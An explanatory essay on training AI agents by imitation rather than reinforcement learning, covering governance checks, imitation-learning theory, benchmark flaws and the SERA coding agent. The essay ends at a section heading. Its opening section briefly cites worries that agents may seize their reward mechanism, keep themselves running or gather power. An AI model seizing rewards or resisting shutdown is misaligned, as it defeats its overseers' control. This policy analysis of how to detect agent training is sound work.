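# AI agents trained by imitation: supervised fine-tuning and distillation of agent trajectories

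## How agents are trained, and why an inspector would look for reinforcement learning

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Developers train agents in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts it according to the reward each attempt earns. In the simplest form of imitation, the model learns from recordings of another agent or a person doing the task, without making attempts of its own.

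The difference matters for policy because several proposals for governing AI would let companies build tools but not autonomous, general-purpose agents. A government that adopted such a rule would need a way to check compliance, and RL on agent tasks is an obvious thing for its inspectors to look for. Inspectors who looked only for RL could miss agents trained entirely by imitation.

### What the proposals object to

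A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and puts probabilities on answers without pursuing goals (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should remove most of the risk of losing control. They worry about capable agents because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps itself running and gathers power. RL adds another problem because a reward only approximates what people want, and a clever enough agent might collect more of it by seizing the reward mechanism than by doing the task.

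The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), objects instead to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants more "Tool AI", his term for systems that lack at least one of these properties and that people can reliably control. To prevent the combination, he would cap the computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of running it at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability for harm, with a "safe harbor" for those who can show that their system is weak, narrow or passive. A licensing regime would follow. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would send all frontier development through a single international body.

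A check for RL is inferred from these arguments, which don't explicitly propose one. Aguirre's provisions concern computation, liability and licensing, and Bengio and colleagues are designing a system rather than an inspection. But if a developer can escape strict liability by showing that its system is passive, somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of passivity. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, and that developers typically add goals afterwards through instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. An inspector could reasonably treat RL as the step where a tool becomes an agent. Aguirre describes chips that could help provide the evidence by producing cryptographic proof of which code, data and amount of computation went into a model.

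But the same passage in Bengio and colleagues shows what a search for RL would miss. Instruction tuning is usually supervised training on examples, with no reward. They add that even an untuned model will act in a goal-directed way if the software around it states a goal at each turn and asks what a person with that goal would do next. They also devote a chapter to warnings about imitation, arguing that because people are agents, a model that copies people also copies their goals, including self-preservation. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. An inspector who looked only for RL would therefore address only about half of these authors' concerns.

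### One task in six steps

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes whenever someone leaves the date field empty. A coding agent might handle the report as follows.

1. It lists the files in the repository and searches for the function that reads dates.
2. It opens the file and reads the function.
3. It writes a short script that passes in an empty date, runs it, and gets the crash.
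4. It edits the function so that an empty date returns nothing.
5. It runs the script again, then the project's existing tests. One of them now fails, because another function relied on the old error, so it edits that function too.
6. It submits a patch, which is a line-by-line list of the changes.

The model only writes text. The harness (many papers say "scaffold") is the software around it that supplies the tools, carries out the actions and feeds the results back in. One complete run, from report to patch, is a rollout. It produces a trajectory, the full record of instructions, reasoning, actions and replies from the environment. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, reports that many trajectories run to 32,000 tokens or more, a token being a word or a piece of one. The verifier is a test or program that determines whether the attempt succeeded. Here it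 might be a test, hidden from the agent, that submits an empty date and checks that nothing breaks.

An agent does everything through text, so any method that teaches a model to continue a text, including imitation, can in principle teach it to behave like an agent.

### The two objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the standard form of imitation. It takes recorded trajectories and makes the model more likely to write what the recorded agent wrote. Training drives down this number, the loss:

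loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the recording, and p is the probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability add the most. The sum usually covers only what the agent wrote, and the environment's replies serve as context. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this method is close to behavior cloning, an older technique that trains a system directly on an expert's recorded actions.

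RL works with the same log-probabilities. In its policy-gradient form, each training step changes the model's weights in proportion to

Σ (r − r̄) · ∇ log p(attempt)

where the sum runs over attempts at a task, r is the reward an attempt earned, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Say the model tries the calendar bug eight times and the verifier passes two of the patches. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. The two successes get a weight of +0.75 and the six failures −0.25, so training makes the first kind of conduct more likely and the second kind less. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Jiang and colleagues write the formula with the raw reward r in place of r − r̄. Subtracting the average leaves the expected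 direction of the update as it was and makes it less noisy.

The formulas differ in who made the attempts and how much each attempt counts. SFT uses attempts made by somebody else and counts them all equally, whether or not they worked, while RL uses the model's own attempts and counts each according to its success. Jiang and colleagues show that an RL run can nevertheless produce exactly the SFT gradient. This happens when the reward is zero unless the model's attempt matches the recorded one word for word, and the reward for a match is one divided by the model's probability of writing it. So an inspector who reads only the lines of code that update the weights may not be able to tell which method is in use. The inspector would also need to know where the text came from and what decided how much each attempt counts.

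Some methods fall on the boundary between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In rejection fine-tuning, a model makes its own attempts, the developer discards the failures, and the model is then trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. Each attempt is in effect weighted one or zero by its success, but the last stage reads from a file like any other SFT run. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token of the student's own attempts, is also hard to classify. Jiang and colleagues use the term RL only for training that generates attempts as it runs. A regulator could choose a wider definition, but would need to settle on one before starting inspections.

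### What each method requires

RL on agent tasks is hard to hide because it needs so much infrastructure. A developer needs many task environments, each with a sandbox where the agent can run code safely, and a verifier for every task. The method learns from what the current version of the model does, so the model has to produce rollouts throughout training, and other software has to coordinate those rollouts with the weight updates across many machines. Shen and colleagues avoided RL partly because of this burden. They use team size as a measure of it, saying that recent RL papers on software agents average twelve or more authors, although the three papers they give counts for have nine, fifteen and nine. They also describe RL as unstable, with results that vary with the settings and even with the random seed.

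SFT requires a file of trajectories and a training run that looks like any other fine-tuning job. Someone had to run an agent in an environment to make the file, but that could have happened a year earlier, at another company and with another model. Shen and colleagues see it as a practical advantage that data generation is separate from training, since a team can improve each on its own. For an inspector, this separation means that the environments, verifiers and rollouts may all be somewhere else or no longer exist.

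Inspectors still have a decent reason to look for RL. Shen and colleagues expect a student model to roughly match its teacher, or modestly exceed it at best. They think RL may be the only way to advance at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. If they are right, a check for RL would detect the leading developers but miss those who copy them. How much that matters depends on how far the copies lag behind, which has to be measured.

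### The two benchmarks and their faults

Most work on open coding agents reports results on SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, collects issues that developers resolved in twelve open-source Python repositories. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. Two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent, act as the verifier: tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. Many of the original problems were vague or had faulty tests, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner subset. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500.

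Eighteen months later the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that requires a detail missing from the issue. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that were not requested. OpenAI chose the 138 because models struggled with them, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem is sound, about 82 of the 500 are faulty, or 16%. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated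 the error rate at 5 to 10% and called it relatively low.

Faulty tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of the release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but its reviewers later audited that set and found broken tasks there too. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

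The harness matters as well. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 and ran key models again, their scores improved significantly. And a patch that passes the tests may still be one that no project would accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), whose title gives the finding, four maintainers from three of the twelve repositories reviewed patches by models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

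Terminal-Bench, the other benchmark that recurs in this literature, tests how well models work in real command-line environments (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*), so its scope is wider than repairing Python libraries. Shen and colleagues call Terminal-Bench more comprehensive, but they use SWE-bench Verified because it allows comparison with more models and because researchers understand its confounding factors better.

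SWE-bench Verified is still useful for comparing training methods. Two students that start from the same base model and run in the same harness face the same bad tests, so a large enough gap between their scores is still informative. On 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from sampling alone, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. Comparisons across papers are less reliable because the harness and context length change along with the method. With imitation, the student can also learn answers along with the skill if the teacher has memorized fixes from the twelve repositories and the recordings come from those repositories.

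## Why errors build up in copied behavior

An agent trained by imitation may match its teacher on short tasks but do worse on long ones. Small errors at each step can lead it into situations its teacher never met, where it has no example to copy. Robotics researchers explained this problem years before anyone trained language models to act as agents.

### A kart that keeps falling off the track

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a person. Each lap the person drove gave about 1,000 pairs of screen image and joystick position. Five times a second, the controller set the steering from a weighted sum of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. The track floats in space, and the game put the kart back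 in the middle of the track whenever it fell off, so the researchers counted falls per lap.

The student trained by behavior cloning kept falling off the track, and more demonstration laps didn't help. The human driver's laps were nearly all alike and had few examples of getting back from the edge. The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each move. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings didn't show what to do when pressed right against one. The cloned student sometimes ended up in that position and often stayed stuck there.

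This is covariate shift. The student learns from situations that the teacher's actions produced, but has to act in situations that its own actions produce. An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a program that sorts photographs can misread one without affecting the next. In the calendar example, the teacher always opens the right file, so its recordings never show an agent noticing that it edited the wrong one and undoing the change.

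The harm from covariate shift depends on how much of the student's input comes from its own earlier outputs. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, with its guess at the previous letter as one of the inputs. Correcting for the shift raised its accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%, because the previous guess was a small part of the input. By contrast, after the first few steps, most of a language agent's context is text that it wrote itself or replies to that text.

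### The bound for cloning and the bound for DAgger

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the student's error rate, which is how often it would choose differently from the expert in the situations the expert visits.

Until its first mistake, the student is still on the expert's path. So the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is no more than the error rate at that step, and over the whole task these chances add up to at most εT. After the mistake, a low error rate on the expert's path guarantees nothing. At worst the student pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Therefore

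extra cost of cloning ≤ εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 10, out of a maximum of 100. At T = 200 it can reach 40. These figures are somewhat pessimistic even for a student that never recovers. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first one spoils about half the task on average, so the extra cost at T = 100 is nearer 5. The cost can still grow with the square of the task length, as it does in constructed problems cited by Ross and colleagues.

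Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training starts with ordinary cloning. Then the student acts, and the expert labels each situation the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The researchers retrain the student on all the data collected so far, including the new labels, and repeat. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. In Mario, where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the best version travelled 3,030 units on average before it died, finished or ran out of time. DAgger is still imitation because it uses no reward, even though the student makes its own attempts. The student also makes its own attempts in DAgger's descendants for language models, such as on-policy distillation.

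To see why this helps, imagine that the student acts for the first t steps of a run and the expert then takes over. Compare that with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two runs differ only in who acts at step t. If student and expert would choose the same action, nothing changes. If they would choose differently, the student's choice adds at most u, the cost of one mistake to an expert who then takes over. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes, and the student errs in a share ε of them, so

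extra cost with DAgger ≤ uεT + a constant

The constant accounts for imperfections in the training procedure. If ε and T stay the same and u = 5, the first term is 0.5, compared with 10 for cloning.

That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means different things in the two formulas. For cloning, it is the error rate on the expert's path. For DAgger, it is the error rate in the situations the student itself reaches, which are more varied and may be harder to learn. If the student's error rate in those situations were 0.02 instead of 0.001, the first term would also be 10. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the constant. And even an expert can't repair some mistakes. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, u is close to T, and the first term is again about εT².

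### A proof that length need not matter

The εT² bound became a standard reason to distrust cloning on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) accepts the bound but fixes the number of recorded trajectories rather than the error rate per step. It then analyzes how well a student performs after training on those trajectories with the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss used in supervised fine-tuning.

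In a simplified version of the argument, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and training picks one student from a million candidates, one of which behaves exactly like the expert. A candidate with probability p of departing from the expert during a run matches n complete recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 recordings, one can be 95% sure that every candidate with p above about 1.7% fails to match at least one recording. So any candidate that matches every recording will follow the expert through an entire run at least 98.3% of the time. The calculation doesn't depend on the run length T, so the guarantee is the same for runs of ten steps and ten thousand.

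Their theorem extends this to students that act partly at random, with a larger constant:

lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, M is the number of candidates, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so it needs more recordings, but the guarantee still doesn't depend on T.

The two results are compatible. If a student departs from the expert in 1.7% of runs, and the departures are isolated, its error rate per step is about 0.00017 for 100-step runs and a hundredth of that for 10,000-step runs. Holding ε at 0.001 while lengthening the task means assuming that the student's per-step accuracy doesn't improve as its recordings get longer. Foster and colleagues show that it does improve under certain assumptions.

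The assumptions matter a good deal:

- The student must be able to represent the expert exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. With separate parameters for each step, the number of candidates grows with T, and DAgger regains an advantage.
- The total reward must not grow with the length of the task. A test that an agent passes or fails at the end meets this condition. If every step earns its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to T.

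Imitation is harder when the expert acts partly at random, as language models normally do. The loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recordings. If every step also earns a reward, a student may need on the order of T² recordings, and in the worst case interactive methods such as DAgger need as many. With a single pass-or-fail reward, the number of recordings needed still doesn't depend on the length of the task.

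Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, varying how long the runs lasted. They gave each student the same network design as its expert, so that it could in principle copy the expert exactly. The gap between student and expert didn't widen in longer runs, and in the Atari game it narrowed slightly. The gap did grow with length in another test, where the student had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, which is harder to copy.

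The kart and Mario experiments, however, probably both violate the first assumption. A linear controller with a few hundred pixels as input can't reproduce a human driver, and the Mario student's input was only a grid of cells around the character, while its expert had access to the game's whole state. These limits may partly explain why extra demonstrations helped so little.

### When the student cannot be the expert

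The technical name for this is misspecification: no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert. Two of the three researchers who wrote the 2024 proof went on to study it with others. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that misspecification can bring back the dependence on length. Even if some available student is close to the expert over whole trajectories, next-token training may pick another whose distance from the expert is about T times as large. (They measure distance by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions.)

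They prove that no training objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those of interactive methods, can avoid a factor of this order in the worst case. The recordings contain enough information to avoid it, but the known way of extracting that information is impractical. They also show that, for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length, given a standard assumption from cryptography. They list distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student, which is how many open agents are made, as one place where misspecification may arise.

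These are worst cases, which may be rare. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in three simulated robot tasks: a two-legged walker running, a dog walking and a humanoid walking. The expert learned by RL with full knowledge of the simulator's state. The student saw only the last three camera frames, which can't always show everything the expert knew. The researchers trained students by cloning and by DAgger on tasks of 50 to 450 steps, with five runs for each length. They scaled the rewards so that a longer task wouldn't show a larger loss just because it had more steps.

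The cloned students fell further behind as the tasks got longer. The DAgger students did too, but less steeply, probably because they had learned to recover. Song and colleagues compare this with the flat curves from 2024 and suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of the dependence on length than a shortage of recordings. They are right to be cautious, because the two results come from different papers. The 2025 students learned from images with a squared-error loss, while the 2024 walker learned from the simulator's state with the logarithmic loss, so the students differed in more than what they could observe.

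In the same experiments, imitation sometimes beat RL. When the robots moved exactly as commanded, DAgger did best on all three tasks and converged faster than RL on camera frames. With random noise added to the motors, RL did better. The paper's theoretical explanation is that when motion is predictable, a student can use past frames to work out what it can't see, and noise makes those frames less informative.

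Human experts introduce another mismatch: they react with a delay, so a student that sees only the current observation can't fully imitate them. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on a set of 90 robot tasks, the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a human operator's action better than the current image did.

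When actions are continuous quantities such as forces, cloning errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is far worse than εT². *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations prevents this exponential growth, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the recordings show how it gets back. The method doesn't require running the student or asking the expert about the student's mistakes.

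### What 0.99 to the power 100 leaves out

The worry about errors in language agents is often explained with a simple calculation. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. The argument depends on every step carrying the same risk, errors being independent, and a single error being fatal.

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a testable prediction in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, every agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long the task would take a person. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life.

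Some evidence supports steady decay. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares three possible curves on 10,664 agent trajectories, and decay by a constant factor per step fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the curve has a threshold or a cliff that a constant risk per step would not produce, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failing.

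METR's own measurements fit a constant risk less well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the task length that models complete 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length they complete half the time, where a constant risk predicts about three. Ord later took this to mean that an agent's risk falls as it gets further into a task, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like this can't establish that. If some tasks are hard and others easy, each with its own constant risk, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easy ones, and the combined curve flattens as it would if risk fell within each task.

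Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Another analysis compared the task length at which models succeed half the time on single attempts with the length at which they succeed half the time on sets of four attempts that must all succeed. In Zhao's model, if risk were constant within each task, the length for sets would be four times shorter, even if tasks differed in difficulty. It was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. So success seems to depend heavily on whether the model can do that particular task at all, and less on chance at each step. Zhao can't tell whether risk rises during a task or whether human time is just a loose measure of difficulty, and some of the results depend on how METR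 obtained the human times. The data count against the formula as a description of agents in general, but they don't isolate the effect of imitation, because they come from general-purpose models with mixed training.

The formula's other weakness is that it assumes agents never correct their errors. Suppose an agent still errs at one step in 100 but notices and undoes nine out of ten of its errors. Then only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the agent's chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Real agents do correct some of their errors. METR's researchers read through failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that newer models were much better than an older GPT-4 at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

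Repair works best when something outside the model exposes the error. In the calendar example, a failed test showed the agent that its first edit had broken another function. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that without such evidence, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves. Compilers and tests give coding agents a lot of this evidence, but an agent negotiating by email might not find out about its mistake for a week.

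A copied agent also has to have learned how to recover when something goes wrong. The kart's human driver could presumably steer back from the edge, but the recordings hardly showed it. Recordings of language agents often do include failed commands and second tries, and developers can add more of these by training on failed or repaired attempts. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a teacher rewrite a small web agent's own failed runs and gained about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over cloning and other baselines, although some of the gain may come from keeping the corrections in the agent's own writing style.

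### A limit set by data and capacity

Imitation therefore need not reach the εT² ceiling, which describes the worst outcome for a student with a fixed error rate when no mistake can be undone. A developer can change both conditions. More recordings reduce the error rate if the student is capable of matching its teacher, and recordings that show recovery reduce the damage from the remaining errors.

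If a student is too small to represent its teacher, more recordings of the same kind won't remove its errors, and in theory those errors can reduce performance more as tasks get longer. No formula yet predicts how much more for a given student on real agent tasks, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. A regulator shouldn't count on accumulating errors to confine copied agents to short tasks, because a developer who runs into that limit can collect better recordings or train a larger student.

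## SERA: a coding agent made by supervised training alone

In January 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released a coding agent called SERA. Shen and colleagues made it by fine-tuning an open model on recordings of stronger open models at work, and did no RL themselves. They published the recordings, the code and most of the costs, so outsiders can check how much SERA gained from imitation. The project was small. Dettmers (2026), one of the researchers, recalls starting with 32 GPUs and five people, and Ai2's release announcement, *Open Coding Agents*, credits most of the work to a single researcher.

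### The method that SERA simplified

SERA grew out of attempts to make an existing kind of data pipeline cheaper. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) built the best-known example, *SWE-smith*, which creates tasks by deliberately breaking working programs. They get a repository's tests running and then create candidate bugs. A language model alters or rewrites a function, a script deletes a condition or changes an operator, or a model undoes an old pull request. They keep only the bugs that make a previously passing test fail, and a language model then writes an issue report about the failure. This gave them 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, none of which are among the twelve in SWE-bench, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

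That price does not include the trajectories. To collect them, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and kept the 36% that passed the tests. They then dropped surplus solutions to the same tasks, which left 5,016 trajectories. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an open model from Alibaba, on these trajectories raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 6.8% to 40.2%.

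Dettmers writes that his team couldn't afford the testing infrastructure, so they planted bugs without checking that anything broke. They accepted a patch if about half of it overlapped with the intended fix. They gave the teacher only vague hints about where the bug was, and it often tidied or restructured the code instead of fixing the planted bug. Training on those runs worked anyway, so the team stopped planting bugs.

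### Two rollouts and a count of matching lines

The resulting method, soft-verified generation, starts from code that works:

1. The software picks a function and one of 51 bug types, which the researchers compiled from studies of real software faults. It tells the teacher model that there is a bug of this type related to this function. Usually there isn't.
2. In the first rollout, the teacher explores the code from that function and changes something. It might handle a missing edge case, correct the documentation or restructure a clumsy passage. The teacher then judges whether its change fits the prompt, and about 2% of rollouts fail this check.
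3. The teacher writes a pull request describing the change, using an example from SWE-bench Verified as a model for the format.
4. In the second rollout, the teacher gets only this description and the original code, and tries to make the same change.
5. The software compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison gives a recall score:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

P₁ is the set of changed lines in the first patch, and P₂ is the set in the second. If the first patch changes 10 lines and the second includes 8 of them, r is 8/10, or 0.8. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1, and unverified if r is 0.

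Extra lines don't lower the score, so a second patch of 40 lines that includes the same 8 also gets 0.8. A good solution written differently could get 0. The pipeline never checks either patch against a test suite, so a high score shows only that the teacher made the same change twice, and both patches could be wrong.

The method needs no working test suite and no real bugs, though the teacher still needs a container to run commands in. Dettmers calculates that a codebase with 1,000 functions could yield 51,000 trajectories, one for each pairing of a function with a bug type. Generating 7,000 trajectories takes 19 GPU-days. Shen and colleagues generated more than 200,000, mostly from 121 of the SWE-smith repositories.

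### The scores

The student was Qwen 3-32B, a newer Alibaba model. The teachers were GLM-4.5-Air and the larger GLM-4.6, both from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers trained the main model, SERA-32B, on second rollouts by GLM-4.6, about 25,000 in all. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified at two context lengths. Context length is the amount of text a model can hold during a run (32K is about 32,000 tokens).

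| Model | How it relates to SERA | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | the student before training | 24.4% | – |
| SERA-32B-GA | the student taught by GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6% | 51.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | teacher | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| SERA-32B | the student taught by GLM-4.6 | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | teacher | 60.8% | – |
| SkyRL-Agent | RL on the same base model | 39.4% | – |
| DeepSWE | RL on the same base model | 42.2% | – |
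| Devstral-Small-2 | rival open-weight model, 24B | 50.0% | 59.1% |

With a 32K-token context, imitation closed about 85% of the gap between the untrained student and GLM-4.5-Air, and about 69% of the wider gap to GLM-4.6. SERA-32B beat both RL-trained models built on the same base. It matched Devstral-Small-2 at 32K but trailed it by 4.9 points at 64K, and Devstral-Small-2 reaches 68.0% at 256K. Shen and colleagues attribute the shortfall at longer contexts partly to training SERA-32B only on text of up to 32K tokens.

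Training worked only when the trajectories included the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers removed it from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below the untrained model. The student also copied behavior that made sense only in the environment where the trajectories were recorded. Inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, it tries to call a "submit" tool that doesn't exist there.

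### How the savings were computed

Shen and colleagues estimate that outperforming the earlier open systems takes 40 GPU-days, which costs $1,920 at $2 an hour for an H100 GPU. At the same hourly price, SkyRL-Agent's RL run cost $9,202 and DeepSWE's $18,360. Based on these figures alone, the RL runs were about five and ten times as expensive.

The claims of 26-fold and 57-fold savings, which Shen and colleagues repeat in their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, come from a fitted curve. They trained students on seven sets of GLM-4.5-Air trajectories, from 400 up to 16,000, and fitted this formula to the scores:

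score = c − a · x^(−b)

Here x is the cost in thousands of dollars, c is the ceiling that the score approaches as spending grows, a sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and b sets how quickly it climbs. They then solved for the cost at which the curve reaches a rival's score. For SkyRL-Agent's 39.4%, that cost is $352, and $9,202 divided by $352 is about 26.

The measured points give a somewhat smaller saving, about 20-fold. Training on 1,500 trajectories cost $280 and gave 38.9%, while 3,000 cost $560 and gave 39.7%. A straight line between them reaches 39.4% at about $465. In this range, a one-point difference in score corresponds to roughly a third of the cost, and scores often differ by more than a point between training runs, so a factor of 15 or 35 would be about as defensible as 26.

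The comparison with SWE-smith is weaker. Shen and colleagues trained their own model on SWE-smith data, scored about 33%, and put the cost at $3,395. Their curve for SERA reaches that score at $60, although the smallest set they actually trained on cost $75. But Yang and colleagues reported 40.2% for their own model, and SERA's measured scores suggest that matching it would cost about $600, which makes the saving closer to fivefold. This correction is rough because the two groups used different test settings.

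Part of the saving also comes from the choice of teacher. A SWE-smith trajectory costs $0.52, most of it for access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a SERA trajectory costs $0.19 on rented GPUs. GLM-4.5-Air also produced better training data. With nearly 5,000 trajectories from SERA's pipeline, the student scored 38.5% when GLM-4.5-Air was the teacher and 30.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, even though the two teachers perform about equally on the benchmark. With Claude as the teacher in both pipelines, the student scored 30.0% on SERA's data and 25.3% on SWE-smith's, so changing the teacher raised the score more than changing the pipeline did.

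The cost of matching Devstral-Small-2 is the least certain figure. Shen and colleagues give $9,000 in their introduction, $7,000 or $15,000 in one appendix, and $6,000, $23,000 or $47,000 in another, depending on the teacher and on who runs it. Ai2 gives $12,000. The measurements behind these estimates stop at about $3,000 and a score of 46.6%, so the estimates are extrapolations. The fitted curve levels off at about 70%, nearly 20 points above the score of the teacher that supplied the data. The formula has no term for the teacher's ability, so it can't show when the student would need a better teacher to keep improving.

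### Why strict checking hardly mattered

Shen and colleagues tested how much verification contributes by training students on second rollouts filtered at four levels of recall, from no minimum to a perfect match. They also trained students on first rollouts, which have no earlier patch to match. Scores were similar at every dataset size up to 7,400 trajectories. The team therefore trained SERA-32B on unverified second rollouts because those were the most plentiful, even though SERA stands for Soft-Verified Efficient Repository Agents.

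Their explanation is that a student model at this stage is mostly learning to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. A run can demonstrate both and still end in a bad patch. If that's right, Yang and colleagues may have lost a lot of useful training data by discarding 64% of Claude's attempts.

The evidence that the filters are equivalent is weak. With three runs per condition, the test for a difference between them gave p = 0.066, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the estimated effect was large. The experiment also varied only how much the patches overlapped, not whether they passed any tests. Shen and colleagues found that recall closely tracks test results across 1,036 SWE-bench evaluations, but their reference patch was a fix known to work, whereas SERA's pipeline doesn't test the reference patch either.

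A closer comparison with test-checked data used Claude 4 Sonnet as the teacher. The student scored 48.5% after training on 5,319 SERA trajectories, against a reported 49.9% for 5,819 trajectories from BugPilot, which uses unit tests. The gap is small enough to make the claim plausible for a model and dataset of this size.

Some researchers still favor strict filtering. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran tests on 102,582 pairs of versions from real pull requests and kept only the 2,308 in which the later version fixed something and broke nothing. They report better students from fewer or comparable numbers of trajectories. Their result doesn't directly contradict SERA's, because their pipeline differs in other ways too. For instance, it uses real changes and requires the agent to run a test before submitting. Shen and colleagues also say that correct code may become necessary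 once a student has learned the basics, which they couldn't test at their scale.

If unverified data is good enough, a developer can produce agent training data without a verifier for each task, which RL would need.

### Passing the teacher on one codebase

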